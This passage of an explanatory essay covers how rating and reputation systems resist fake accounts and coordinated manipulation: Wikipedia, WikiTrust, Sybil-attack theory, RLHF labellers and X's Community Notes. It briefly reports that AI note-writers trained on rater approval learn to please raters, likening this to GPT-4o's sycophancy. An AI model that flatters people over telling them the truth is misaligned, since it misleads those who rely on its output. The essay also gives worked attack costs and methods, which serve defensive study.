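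Members of that website noticed that both accounts wrote "albeit" as "all be it". Habits like this can persist when someone changes computer or internet connection, so they are useful against people who know how to avoid CheckUser. But someone has to remember the banned user well to notice them, and two strangers can make the same spelling mistake. Publishing the clue also warns the banned user, and one reader complained that Icewhiz would now know what to avoid.

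Several editors proposed running CheckUser on every candidate. The first objection was privacy, which weakened somewhat when others pointed out that officials already used such data to verify election results. A better objection was that the check could flag far more innocent people than impostors. Suppose that two candidates in 2,000 are banned users in disguise, and that the check catches one of them but wrongly matches 1% of innocent candidates, perhaps because they share a university network. It would then flag about 20 innocent people and one impostor. The check is much more useful when there is already another reason to suspect a candidate.

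Matching accounts doesn't help when they belong to different people. In September 2021, a month before the Eostrix case, the Foundation banned seven users and removed administrator rights from 12 more after investigating a group called Wikimedians of Mainland China, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"*. The group had almost 300 members. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) quotes the Foundation's concern about infiltration of elected bodies and of positions with access to personal information. Members had also reportedly canvassed elsewhere to get mainland administrators elected.

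A group like this can get its members elected to trusted positions with real votes from real editors. Local elections cannot easily remove them, because the same editors would vote. The Foundation could act because it stood outside the Chinese Wikipedia's elections. It acted again in December 2022, when it banned 16 people from the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of the Arabic Wikipedia. But volunteers have to trust an outside body whose evidence they mostly cannot see.

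### Judging authors by whether their text survives

Wikipedia keeps every old version of its articles, so it is possible to measure how long each author's work lasts. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposed rating authors by this measure, without asking anyone to vote. The system became known as WikiTrust.

When someone edits an article and leaves an earlier author's words in place, the program treats this as a vote for that author. Suppose the author added $n$ words, a fraction $f$ of them is still there, and the later editor has reputation $R$. With the constants that Adler and de Alfaro chose, the author gains

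$$7.85\, f\, n^{0.6} \ln(1+R)$$

points. Everyone starts at 0.1 and nobody can exceed 22,026. If 100 words survive intact, the author gains about 12 points when the later editor is a newcomer and about 1,240 when that editor has the maximum. The logarithm keeps this ratio to about 100, although the two editors' reputations differ by a factor of 220,000. The program gives credit for at most ten later versions, so the first authors of a popular article can't collect points forever.

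A second rule covers deletions and rearrangements, and it is also how authors lose points. Let $d$ be roughly the number of words someone would have to change to turn one version into another. The program compares the article before the author's edit, just after it, and at some later time:

$$\frac{d(\text{before},\text{later})-d(\text{after},\text{later})}{d(\text{before},\text{after})}$$

The score is +1 if later editors keep the change and −1 if they undo it completely. If someone rewrites the author's new paragraph at the same length, the score is +0.5, because the program counts a replaced word as half a change. The author still gets credit for starting the paragraph. The program then adjusts the score so that small faults carry no penalty, but multiplies any remaining penalty by 19.

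This makes some kinds of cheating seen on other platforms harder. To hurt a rival, an attacker has to undo the rival's work, and loses points if somebody restores it. Retaliation by a vandal does little harm, because a reversal by someone with a low reputation carries little weight. Copying existing text earns no credit, and splitting one edit into several consecutive ones earns no extra credit.

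Adler and de Alfaro tuned the system on the Italian Wikipedia and tested it on the French one. They used each author's reputation at the time of an edit to predict whether others would soon undo the edit. For comparison, they ranked authors by their number of edits. The table leaves out anonymous editors.

| | Surviving text | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| French: work by low-ranked authors that others soon undid | 23.9% | 21.6% |
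| French: soon-undone work that came from low-ranked authors | 32.2% | 28.3% |
| Italian: work by low-ranked authors that others soon undid | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| Italian: soon-undone work that came from low-ranked authors | 19.4% | 19.1% |

On the French Wikipedia, other editors soon undid a quarter of the work by low-ranked authors, compared with 5.7% of all edits, measured by the amount of text changed. A low reputation was therefore a real warning, but most of the work by low-ranked authors was not soon undone. Many of them ranked low because they were new, since the program starts everyone near the bottom to discourage whitewashing.

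Being undone is also an imperfect sign of bad work. Seven volunteers rated 680 edits to the Italian Wikipedia. Of the edits that others had soon undone, the volunteers judged 66% of those by low-reputation authors to be bad, but only 16% of those by everyone else. Good edits to articles about current events, for example, can be undone because they go out of date within hours.

WikiTrust's small advantage over counting edits is the most surprising result. Adler and de Alfaro think edit counts did well only because the editors didn't know they would be ranked by them. Once a count brings rewards, people will make useless edits to raise it, as some now do to reach 500 edits. This is plausible, but the editors had no reason to game WikiTrust either, because the test used old data for both.

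They could have gamed it quite easily, because text can survive when nobody has looked at it as well as when people have checked it. Suppose one new fake account adds 100 words to an article that nobody reads, and a second new one edits the page without changing them. The first account gains about 12 points, which lifts it out of the low-reputation group, whose limit is about 6.4. If the second account then adds 100 words and the first edits the page without changing those, the second gains about 320 points.

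*Robust content-driven reputation* (2008) acknowledges that existing systems were open to such attacks and presents an algorithm to stop them. Under this algorithm, a group of fake accounts can't raise the reputation of its highest-rated account without doing useful work, and it gains nothing by splitting a contribution among several accounts. An edit counts as useful if it moves the article in a direction consistent with what high-reputation users do. The algorithm would stop the two accounts above, but an account like Eostrix could still have earned a high reputation, because its work was useful. If an organised group already held most of the high reputations, its members would have a lot of influence over what counted as useful.

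WikiTrust's developers offered it as a Firefox add-on that shaded doubtful text orange. Wikipedia never built it into the site, and the server behind the add-on eventually went offline. Editors therefore never had much to gain by gaming WikiTrust, and its results come from people who weren't trying to game it.

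## What a weighting rule can guarantee against fake accounts

Unlike WikiTrust's tests, a mathematical proof can cover people who are trying to game a system, even with tricks nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Economists and computer scientists have proved several such results since the late 1990s, many of them about what no rule can do.

### Why newcomers have to pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can drop a name with a bad record and take a new one for free. In their model, many people meet in random pairs each round, and each person chooses to deal honestly or cheat. Two honest partners gain 1 each. A cheat who meets an honest partner gains 2 and the partner loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see every name's history. After each round, a fraction $\alpha$ of the people leave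 for good, and newcomers replace them.

If people can't change names, honesty is easy to sustain: everyone cheats those who broke the rules in the previous round and deals honestly with everyone else, including newcomers. If people can change names freely, a cheat can take the payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well.

Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established members, by enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. In their version, newcomers deal honestly while established members sometimes cheat them, and the average gain per round falls from 1 to about $1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a member leaves in a given round. If people stay for ten rounds on average, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%.

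"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proves that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than letting established members cheat newcomers. Established members must expect to earn more than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and returning under a new name. Letting them cheat newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. In each such deal the newcomer loses 2 points and the established member gains 1, which creates a gap of 3 for a combined loss of 1.

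In a large population, making newcomers pay only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them, because somebody cheats or presses the wrong key in almost every round.

A rating scheme can require newcomers to do work that doesn't count yet. Li's formula does this by giving an evaluator with no record a weight of zero.

The obvious alternative, an entry fee, is hard to set when some people are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money matters a hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor. A fee that cancels a rich cheat's gain of 1 would have to be about 100, but a poor member who stays for ten rounds can expect to gain only about 10.

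Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one pseudonym that they cannot replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and issues them a single certificate for each community, and members distrust anyone without one. The intermediary need not learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which names the pseudonym, but the signer never sees the letter.

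Limiting each person to one certificate would restore full cooperation in Friedman and Resnick's model without exposing anyone's name. If the Arbitration Committee was right about Eostrix, the limit would also have stopped that candidacy, unless the person had borrowed someone else's identity to get a second certificate. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their identities.

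### Why somebody has to check identities

The pseudonym scheme depends on a trusted intermediary. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave fake accounts their technical name, Douceur asked whether a network of computers could do without such an intermediary. Without a central authority, a computer can either test strangers itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

A test can only require something that one party could not do twice, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as 50 people. Unless all the tests take place at the same moment, even that limit disappears, because the attacker can solve one puzzle after another. Traupman mentions that some sites use CAPTCHAs to slow down automated sign-ups, but these have the same weakness, since one patient person can solve a thousand of them.

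Vouching makes things worse, because if three existing members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three fakes in can admit any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, an attacker can exploit this with even one weak computer. With 3,000 honest members, three of whom must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three and get 1,000 fakes admitted.

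Douceur concludes that without a central authority, fakes are always possible unless everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else simultaneously, and an account needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The argument does not apply to companies such as Amazon or Appen, which can act as the central authority. But their protection depends on what they check, since an email address is much easier to duplicate than a passport.

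### Rules that treat all accounts alike

In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that fake accounts gain no advantage once they get in. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of who trusts whom, so the scores would stay the same if the accounts swapped names.

The reason is that an attacker can copy the pattern. Suppose the attacker registers a fake for every account on a site and makes the fakes trust one another exactly as the real accounts do. The fake copy of the most trusted member then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule has to give both the same score. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can protect its rankings even from attackers who add just one extra account. That includes PageRank, the method Google made famous for ranking web pages.

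A rule can escape the theorem by starting from an account the operator already trusts. EigenTrust, a widely cited method for pooling trust ratings, also relies on accounts chosen in advance. In the max-flow method, trust flows from the chosen source through links of limited capacity, and an account's score is the largest amount that can reach it. Suppose honest members' links to an attacker's account have a total capacity of 5. The attacker can create a million fakes behind that account, but any trust that reaches them must pass through the same links, so none can score more than 5.

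This stops an attacker from raising its score, but the attacker can still improve its rank by cutting outgoing links, which can lower other accounts' scores. A related method, PathRank, prevents this too by scoring each account on its best single path from the source. An attacker can then damage only the paths of accounts that already rank lower.

Neither guarantee is enough for a vote. If the rule calculates each score separately, 1,000 fakes can each score 5 and together cast votes worth 5,000. To prevent this, the operator has to send all the votes through the network at once, so that the fakes share the 5 units. The operator also has to choose the source well. Even then, honest members can be persuaded to trust the wrong person.

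### The influence limiter

Another approach is to judge each rater by whether they have improved the system's predictions, rather than by who trusts whom. Resnick and Sami published a rule of this kind in 2007 and summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for sites that recommend books or films to a particular user, and it treats that user's own later rating as the truth.

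The operator chooses $n$, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and $c$, the total harm to tolerate from them. Each new account starts with a credit of $c/n$.

Raters report one at a time, and the system keeps a forecast $q$, between 0 and 1, that the item is good. Let $r$ be what the forecast would become if the system fully believed the next rater, and let $R$ be that rater's credit. The system moves only part of the way:

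$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,q+\beta\, r,\qquad \beta=\min(1,R)$$

Once the truth $y$ is known (1 for good, 0 for bad), the system compares the squared errors of the two forecasts and adjusts the credit:

$$R_{\text{new}}=R+\beta\left[(q-y)^2-(r-y)^2\right]$$

A rater gains credit for pulling the forecast towards the truth and loses credit for pulling it away. Squared errors here lie between 0 and 1, so a rater can lose at most $\beta$ on one rating. Since $\beta$ is never more than the rater's credit, credit can't fall below zero. A rater who makes the forecast worse loses at least as much credit as the harm done, measured by the increase in squared error. An account that starts with $c/n$ credit can therefore do at most $c/n$ of net harm in its lifetime, so $n$ such accounts can do at most $c$ in total.

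Suppose an attacker has 1,000 fake accounts and the operator has set $c$ to 1, so each starts with a credit of 0.001. The item is good, and honest raters have brought the forecast to 0.9. The first fake account rates the item as worthless, which lowers the forecast to 0.8991, and the account loses 99% of its credit. If all 1,000 do the same, the forecast drops to 0.33.

This does serious damage to one item, but it uses up 79% of the fakes' combined credit. On the next such item, they can lower the forecast only to 0.73, and their influence keeps shrinking after that. A simple average of 100 honest raters who say 0.9 and 1,000 fakes who say 0 would give a forecast of 0.08 on every item.

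The limit applies to total harm over all items, so the attacker can still concentrate the harm on one. An operator who needs to protect individual items has to choose a smaller $c$. With $c = 0.1$, the same attack would lower the first forecast only to 0.81.

The rule also makes some kinds of reputation farming unprofitable. Repeating what earlier raters have said earns almost nothing, because the forecast already reflects their ratings. Two fake accounts also gain nothing overall if one spoils a forecast and the other repairs it, because the first loses at least as much credit as the second gains.

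Someone can still earn credit through honest ratings and use it later to lie. The harm from those lies is at most the good the honest ratings did plus the small starting allowance. But the calculation counts every item equally, so a patient cheat could earn credit by rating cheap novels honestly and use it to lie about a medical textbook.

Resnick and Sami also note that they measure only the immediate effect of a rating, while a recommender may use that rating to interpret later ones. An attacker who knows the algorithm could exploit this delayed effect.

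### What the protection costs honest raters

A small starting credit also limits the influence of honest newcomers at first. Suppose the forecast is always 0.5 before an expert newcomer reports, and the expert would move it to 0.78 in the right direction. Fully adopting the expert's forecast would reduce the squared error by about 0.2, so the expert's credit grows by about 20% per item. Starting from 0.001, the expert needs 38 items to reach full influence. If the operator wants protection against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the expert needs 76.

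The information lost therefore grows much more slowly than the number of fakes. In 2007, Resnick and Sami proved that the influence limiter discards information at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater. In 2008, they proved that any rule with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from every honest rater.

The proof uses fake accounts that guess. Among 1,000 accounts that toss a coin for each yes/no question, about one will get the first ten right. Li's formula would give that account a weight of 2.40, more than the 2.20 that a rater known to be right 90% of the time should get. Ten correct answers are therefore too few to tell an expert from the luckiest of 1,000 guessers, and twenty are too few when there are a million guessers.

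If an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts, no number of correct answers is enough to show that an account can be trusted, so a safe rule has to ignore everybody. A weighting rule therefore cannot fully replace identity checks, but even a weak check makes the problem manageable if it keeps the number of fakes in the thousands.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) extends guarantees of limited damage to cover cases where users deal with one another and may get different payoffs from the same deal, as buyers and sellers do on eBay.

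### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the truth

For many questions, the operator never learns the true answer. It could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this discourages honest reports of unusual experiences. Loiseau gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with 85% probability if the quality is high and 45% if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that another buyer had a good one, so anyone paid for agreement would report a good experience.

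Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects for this. The operator treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. A "good" report implies a 71% chance that the other rater will also say "good", while a "bad" report implies 54%. The operator then pays each rater according to the logarithm of the probability that their report gave to what the other rater actually said. With 2 dollars added to keep the payments positive, Loiseau's example gives:

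| Report | Other rater says "good" | Other rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| "Bad" | $1.38 | $1.23 |

If the other rater is honest, a buyer with a bad experience can expect $1.31 for admitting it and $1.24 for lying. A buyer with a good experience also does better by telling the truth. The logarithm has this effect because it gives the highest expected payment to people who forecast what they believe.

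The method requires the operator to know the probabilities in advance and the raters to share those beliefs. The reward for honesty here is only a few cents. The operator can multiply all the payments, but outbidding a seller who offers a free product for praise will be expensive.

Collusion is a worse problem. If everyone says "good" regardless of what happened, everyone gets $1.66, more than the $1.37 that honest raters average. Nobody gains by switching to "bad", which would pay only $1.38. Loiseau considers such outcomes less likely than honest reporting. That may be right for strangers who never communicate, but an owner of several fake accounts can coordinate them without having to trust anyone, and the payments then reward the dishonest ratings they were supposed to prevent.

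### Labellers with an agenda

Some raters care more about what the system will do with their answers than about payment. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who compare a model's outputs and want the trained model to suit their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever get a model they like better by misreporting those preferences.

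They show that one existing method, designed to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction, can produce an almost arbitrarily bad model because of a single strategic labeller. In their proof, that labeller disagrees strongly with the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose one labeller wants answers to promote a company and nine do not. If promotional answers contain more bullet points, the one labeller can pretend to love bullet points, and the other nine won't counter this because they have no opinion on them.

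Removing the incentive completely can greatly reduce labellers' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections. It implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller's preferences or always choose between the same two options. Suppose a method follows one of ten labellers, who values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for an average of 0.1, although B would have given 0.999.

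One compromise is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. A labeller who exaggerates can shift an average as far as they like, but can hardly move a median. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values.

This works if training can adjust every feature independently, which rules out the bullet-point trick. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided each labeller's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. With $k$ labellers, the loss in average satisfaction has one part that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ and another that grows like $k\sqrt{d/n}$. More labellers therefore help only if each also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of labellers requires four times as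 many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the estimation problem by assuming that people report their preferences directly. It shows that holding a separate vote on each question the model will face is strategyproof, because a vote records only which side someone is on and so can't be exaggerated. Such a vote also ignores how much people care, so an answer wins even if the six people who favor it each gain 1 and the four who oppose it each lose 10.

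Following one labeller chosen at random is strategyproof too. But these guarantees apply to people who each have one account. An attacker with 1,000 of 1,100 accounts controls both the median and the vote, and has a 91% chance of owning the account chosen at random.

### Which guarantees need the truth

Of these methods, only the influence limiter needs the truth about an item to become known later. Fake accounts lose no credit for lying about items whose truth never comes out. In the example above, the 1,000 accounts could lower the forecast from 0.9 to 0.33 on every such item, and the limit on total harm would not apply. Resnick and Sami list selection bias, which arises when users rate only some items, among the unsolved problems.

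Peer prediction and strategyproof training don't require knowing the truth about the items being rated, but both depend on assumptions about the raters. Max-flow and PathRank need a trusted starting point instead, and Friedman and Resnick's dues need a public record of who cheated. The impossibility results of Douceur and of Cheng and Friedman don't involve the truth about the items. Resnick and Sami's lower bound is more discouraging for anyone who can check answers, because it holds even when the truth about every item eventually comes out.

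## Community Notes on X: raters placed by their voting history

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write short corrections, called notes, for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Political disputes have no agreed correct answers, and a majority vote would let the larger camp decide. X therefore shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

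Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. By January 2025 contributors had cast 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Only 7.9% of the notes had the status "helpful", which puts them on public display. Another 4.0% were "not helpful", and the rest needed more ratings. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programmes.

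### Measuring agreement between opponents

The core of the scoring program predicts every rating, counted as 1, 0.5 or 0, with one formula:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the leniency of rater $u$, and $i_n$ is the quality of note $n$. The last term multiplies the rater's position by the note's position on a single scale. The scale has no preset meaning. The program chooses the values that best reproduce past ratings, so two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up on opposite sides. In practice the scale follows politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes negative positions as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning.

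When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive, and the formula predicts a good rating even if the note is mediocre. To appear, a note must have a quality of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks.

The program also penalizes values far from zero, and the penalty on a note's quality is five times the penalty on its position. If either could explain a note's support, the program tends to attribute that support to position. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on quality works like adding nine ratings from imaginary users who find no merit in the note.

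Suppose 20 people of average leniency rate a note, and each of them stands at either 0.5 or −0.5. With these penalties, and with the overall mean and the average leniency both at 0.17, the formula gives:

| Ratings | Note's quality | Note's position | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from one side, all "helpful" | 0.24 | 0.61 | No |
| 10 from each side, all "helpful" | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.11 | 0.74 | No |

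The first two notes both have unanimous support, but only the second appears. More support from the same side would hardly help the first note, whose quality would reach only 0.29 after a thousand "helpful" ratings.

This caution makes the system slow. Laprevotte examined 529,847 pending notes that had passed every main test except the one for quality. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Notes that appear take 26 hours on average, and by then most of the people who will see the post have usually seen it.

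### How contributors gain and lose influence

Under the entry rules Twitter described in 2022, contributors needed a verified phone number, at least six months on the site and no recent violations. New contributors start with a score of zero, raise it by rating notes in line with the eventual outcome, and may write notes once they reach five. Those who repeatedly write unhelpful notes can temporarily lose that right.

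Raters have a record too. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of eligible ratings, $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final status, and $h$ is how many clearly abusive notes the person called helpful. The program ignores anyone below 0.66 when it calculates the final scores. Someone who matched the outcome 80 times out of 100 has a score of 0.80. Praising one abusive note lowers it to 0.70, and praising a second lowers it to 0.60, so the person's ratings stop counting.

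A rating counts toward this record only if it was made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the outcome was known. Otherwise people could build a perfect record by rating old notes whose status is already public. As with other scores based on agreement, raters can still score well by making the same mistakes as everyone else.

Above the cut-off, a rater with a score of 0.95 has the same influence as one with 0.67. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose a graded weight instead in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The older methods for estimating reliability would work badly here, because a partisan who always votes the same way looks consistent and therefore reliable. Goyal and colleagues first subtract the part of each rating that leniency and position explain. They then give more weight to raters for whom the remainder tracks the estimated quality of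 notes.

They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On widely seen notes, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the old one, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so the tests on real ratings can show how quickly and steadily the scores settle, but not whether they are right. An attacker who patiently rated ordinary notes well would presumably earn a high weight.

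### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has let AI programs propose notes, though only human contributors' ratings decide which ones appear. Of these programs, X's own writes by far the most notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. DiResta reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that all six of the dominant AI writers belong to X.

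X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day based on how its earlier notes were rated. The writer's score is its number of "helpful" notes minus its number of "not helpful" ones, divided by its total, leaving out notes that few people have rated. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A developer whose program submits many poor notes therefore soon has to stop. In February 2026, X also introduced notes that its chatbot Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

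Raters seem to like notes written by AI. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes had usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18.

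However, X trains its AI writer on what contributors have found helpful, which isn't necessarily accurate. The writer will learn to please raters, as GPT-4o did, and requiring it to please both sides prevents only some ways of doing this. The writer also deletes its own notes when they look hopeless, sometimes after three ratings. This saves contributors' time but gives the earliest raters a lot of influence.

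### Manufactured diversity

If a conservative and a progressive both call a note helpful, it probably is, because they have little else in common that would lead them to agree. But Community Notes estimates raters' positions only from their past ratings, which they choose and which may not reflect their beliefs. One person with several accounts can give each a different rating history, so that the accounts look like political opponents, and then have them all support the same note.

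Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested this in simulations on public data, without touching the live site. Their 100 simulated accounts managed to spread themselves between about −0.4 and 0.4, which covers most of the range that real raters occupy. The team then calculated how many recent notes such accounts could lift over the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten ratings:

| Notes with a quality below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
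|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, but that assumes more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. For the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Not every note in the lower half is false or badly written. The penalty holds down the score of any note with few ratings, so some of these notes may be good ones that few people have seen. The attack could not succeed on notes that both sides had already rejected.

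Another, stranger weakness of the model is that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality. The note above has 20 "helpful" ratings from people at 0.5. If somebody at 1.0 rates it "not helpful", its quality rises from 0.24 to 0.28. The model had attributed much of the support to shared politics, but someone even further to that side has now rejected the note. Politics therefore explains the support less well, and the model attributes more of it to the note's quality.

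### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note as

$$C=n_v\,(n_a c_a+c_v)$$

plus the cost of analysing X's public data, which they put at almost nothing. Here $n_v$ is the number of ratings the attacker needs, $n_a$ is the number of accounts needed for each rating, $c_a$ is the cost of an account and $c_v$ is the cost of casting a rating. With ten ratings, one account for each, $3 for a month of phone service and five cents of labour per rating, the total is $30.50.

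This estimate leaves out most of the work. In the simulation, each account cast 100 ratings to establish its position. At five cents per rating, that would add $50 for ten accounts, though automation could make it cheaper. An account must also be six months old, and paying for the phone number throughout would cost $18 instead of $3. But an attacker can reuse the accounts, which spreads these costs over many notes.

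The estimate also covers only the core formula and assumes that nobody else reacts. But a note that reaches the public attracts more ratings, so a bad one may soon disappear. The $30 figure suggests that the formula alone offers little protection, but it probably isn't what a false note on X would actually cost.

### How few raters can hide a good note

An attacker may prefer to keep a correction off a post. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied this by running X's published code on invented ratings. They created 20,000 notes, each with a set position and quality, and 10,750 raters, each with a set position and leniency. The raters cast about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. Because the researchers had set each note's quality, they could count the program's mistakes.

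When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the program left only 1.3% of the good notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it left 30% to 40% of them unpublished, even though the raters were still honest and were not polarised.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated poor notes normally but reversed their verdicts on good ones. When these made up about 12% of all raters, the program published no good notes. The 0.66 cut-off is supposed to remove bad raters, and it worked well when there were fewer of them. But it compares each rater with the consensus, and at about 12% the bad raters had shifted the consensus so far that they no longer seemed wrong.

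A group that attacked only notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them, and notes leaning the other way still appeared as usual. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, as little as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

Even these small shares represent many people. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, and 12% of them is 138,000. The raters' behavior in the simulation was also invented, but the simulation used the program's own assumptions, which should have made the test easier to pass.

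Removing one chosen note takes far fewer people. In Laprevotte's simulation of the core formula, a single established account could remove 24.4% of the notes on display. Five accounts could remove 66.4%, but could promote only 4.0% of pending notes. Removal is easier because most published notes barely qualify, with a median quality of 0.416. Even the note above that all 20 raters liked would fall from 0.46 to 0.38 if three neutral people rated it "not helpful".

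Columbia Journalism Review describes a case where something like this may have happened. A note gained "helpful" status within hours, and then a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to vote it down. After about a day, the note lost that status. Ordinary raters may have contributed, so the timing does not prove that the campaign worked, but the researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The subscribers were presumably real people, so checking phone numbers would not have stopped them.

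Laprevotte proposes a rule that would make notes harder to suppress. It publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong on eight measures as the evidence for five notes X has already published, and would remain so after one more hostile rating. If X added this rule to the core formula, a single account could suppress 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%. But five accounts could promote 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4.0%, because the rule would publish bad notes as well as good ones on less evidence.

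### X's defences

X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them. This works well against attackers who reuse the same accounts, because each reuse makes the pattern clearer. A group that acts only once leaves much less evidence, and honest people with similar interests will sometimes look coordinated.

X also recalculates each note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings. This limits what a few very active accounts can do, but it would not exclude ten accounts that seldom rate anything. X's requirement of at least four more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings from each side would not help much either, because accounts with manufactured positions can supply them.

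The most promising defence came from Selvam and colleagues' work. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, instead of waiting for them to find the notes themselves. It now also calculates a quality score for each note from these requested ratings alone, and does not publish the note if that score differs too much from the ordinary one.

Random requests are expensive to attack because an attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asks 1% of contributors about a given note, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them asked. In the cost formula, $n_a$ rises from 1 to 100, and the price of a note rises from $30.50 to about $3,000.

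Even that is probably too low, because X will also ask honest contributors. Suppose there are a million of them, and the attacker wants to supply a tenth of the requested ratings. If everyone answers, the attacker needs about 111,000 fake accounts, which cost $333,000 for a month of phone service. But real people often ignore such requests, while the attacker can have every fake account answer. If only one honest contributor in ten answers, the attacker needs only about 11,000 accounts, which cost $33,000. A platform that relies on random requests therefore has good reason to make them easy to answer.

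Requested ratings are also scarce. In one set of 11,498 unpublished notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had the three requested ratings needed for a comparison. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the new check can only block a note. Hostile raters have an easier attack, which is to push a good note below the threshold, and the check does nothing to reverse that.

### Open code and data

X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Attackers can use these to work out roughly where the program has placed their accounts. Selvam and colleagues see no way to make that analysis much harder without giving up the openness.

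Stack Overflow keeps the limits in its vote checks secret for this reason, though cheats can work them out. Random requests still work when everyone knows about them, as long as nobody can predict whom X will ask. Likewise, the influence limiter's bound on total harm holds even if its rule is public.

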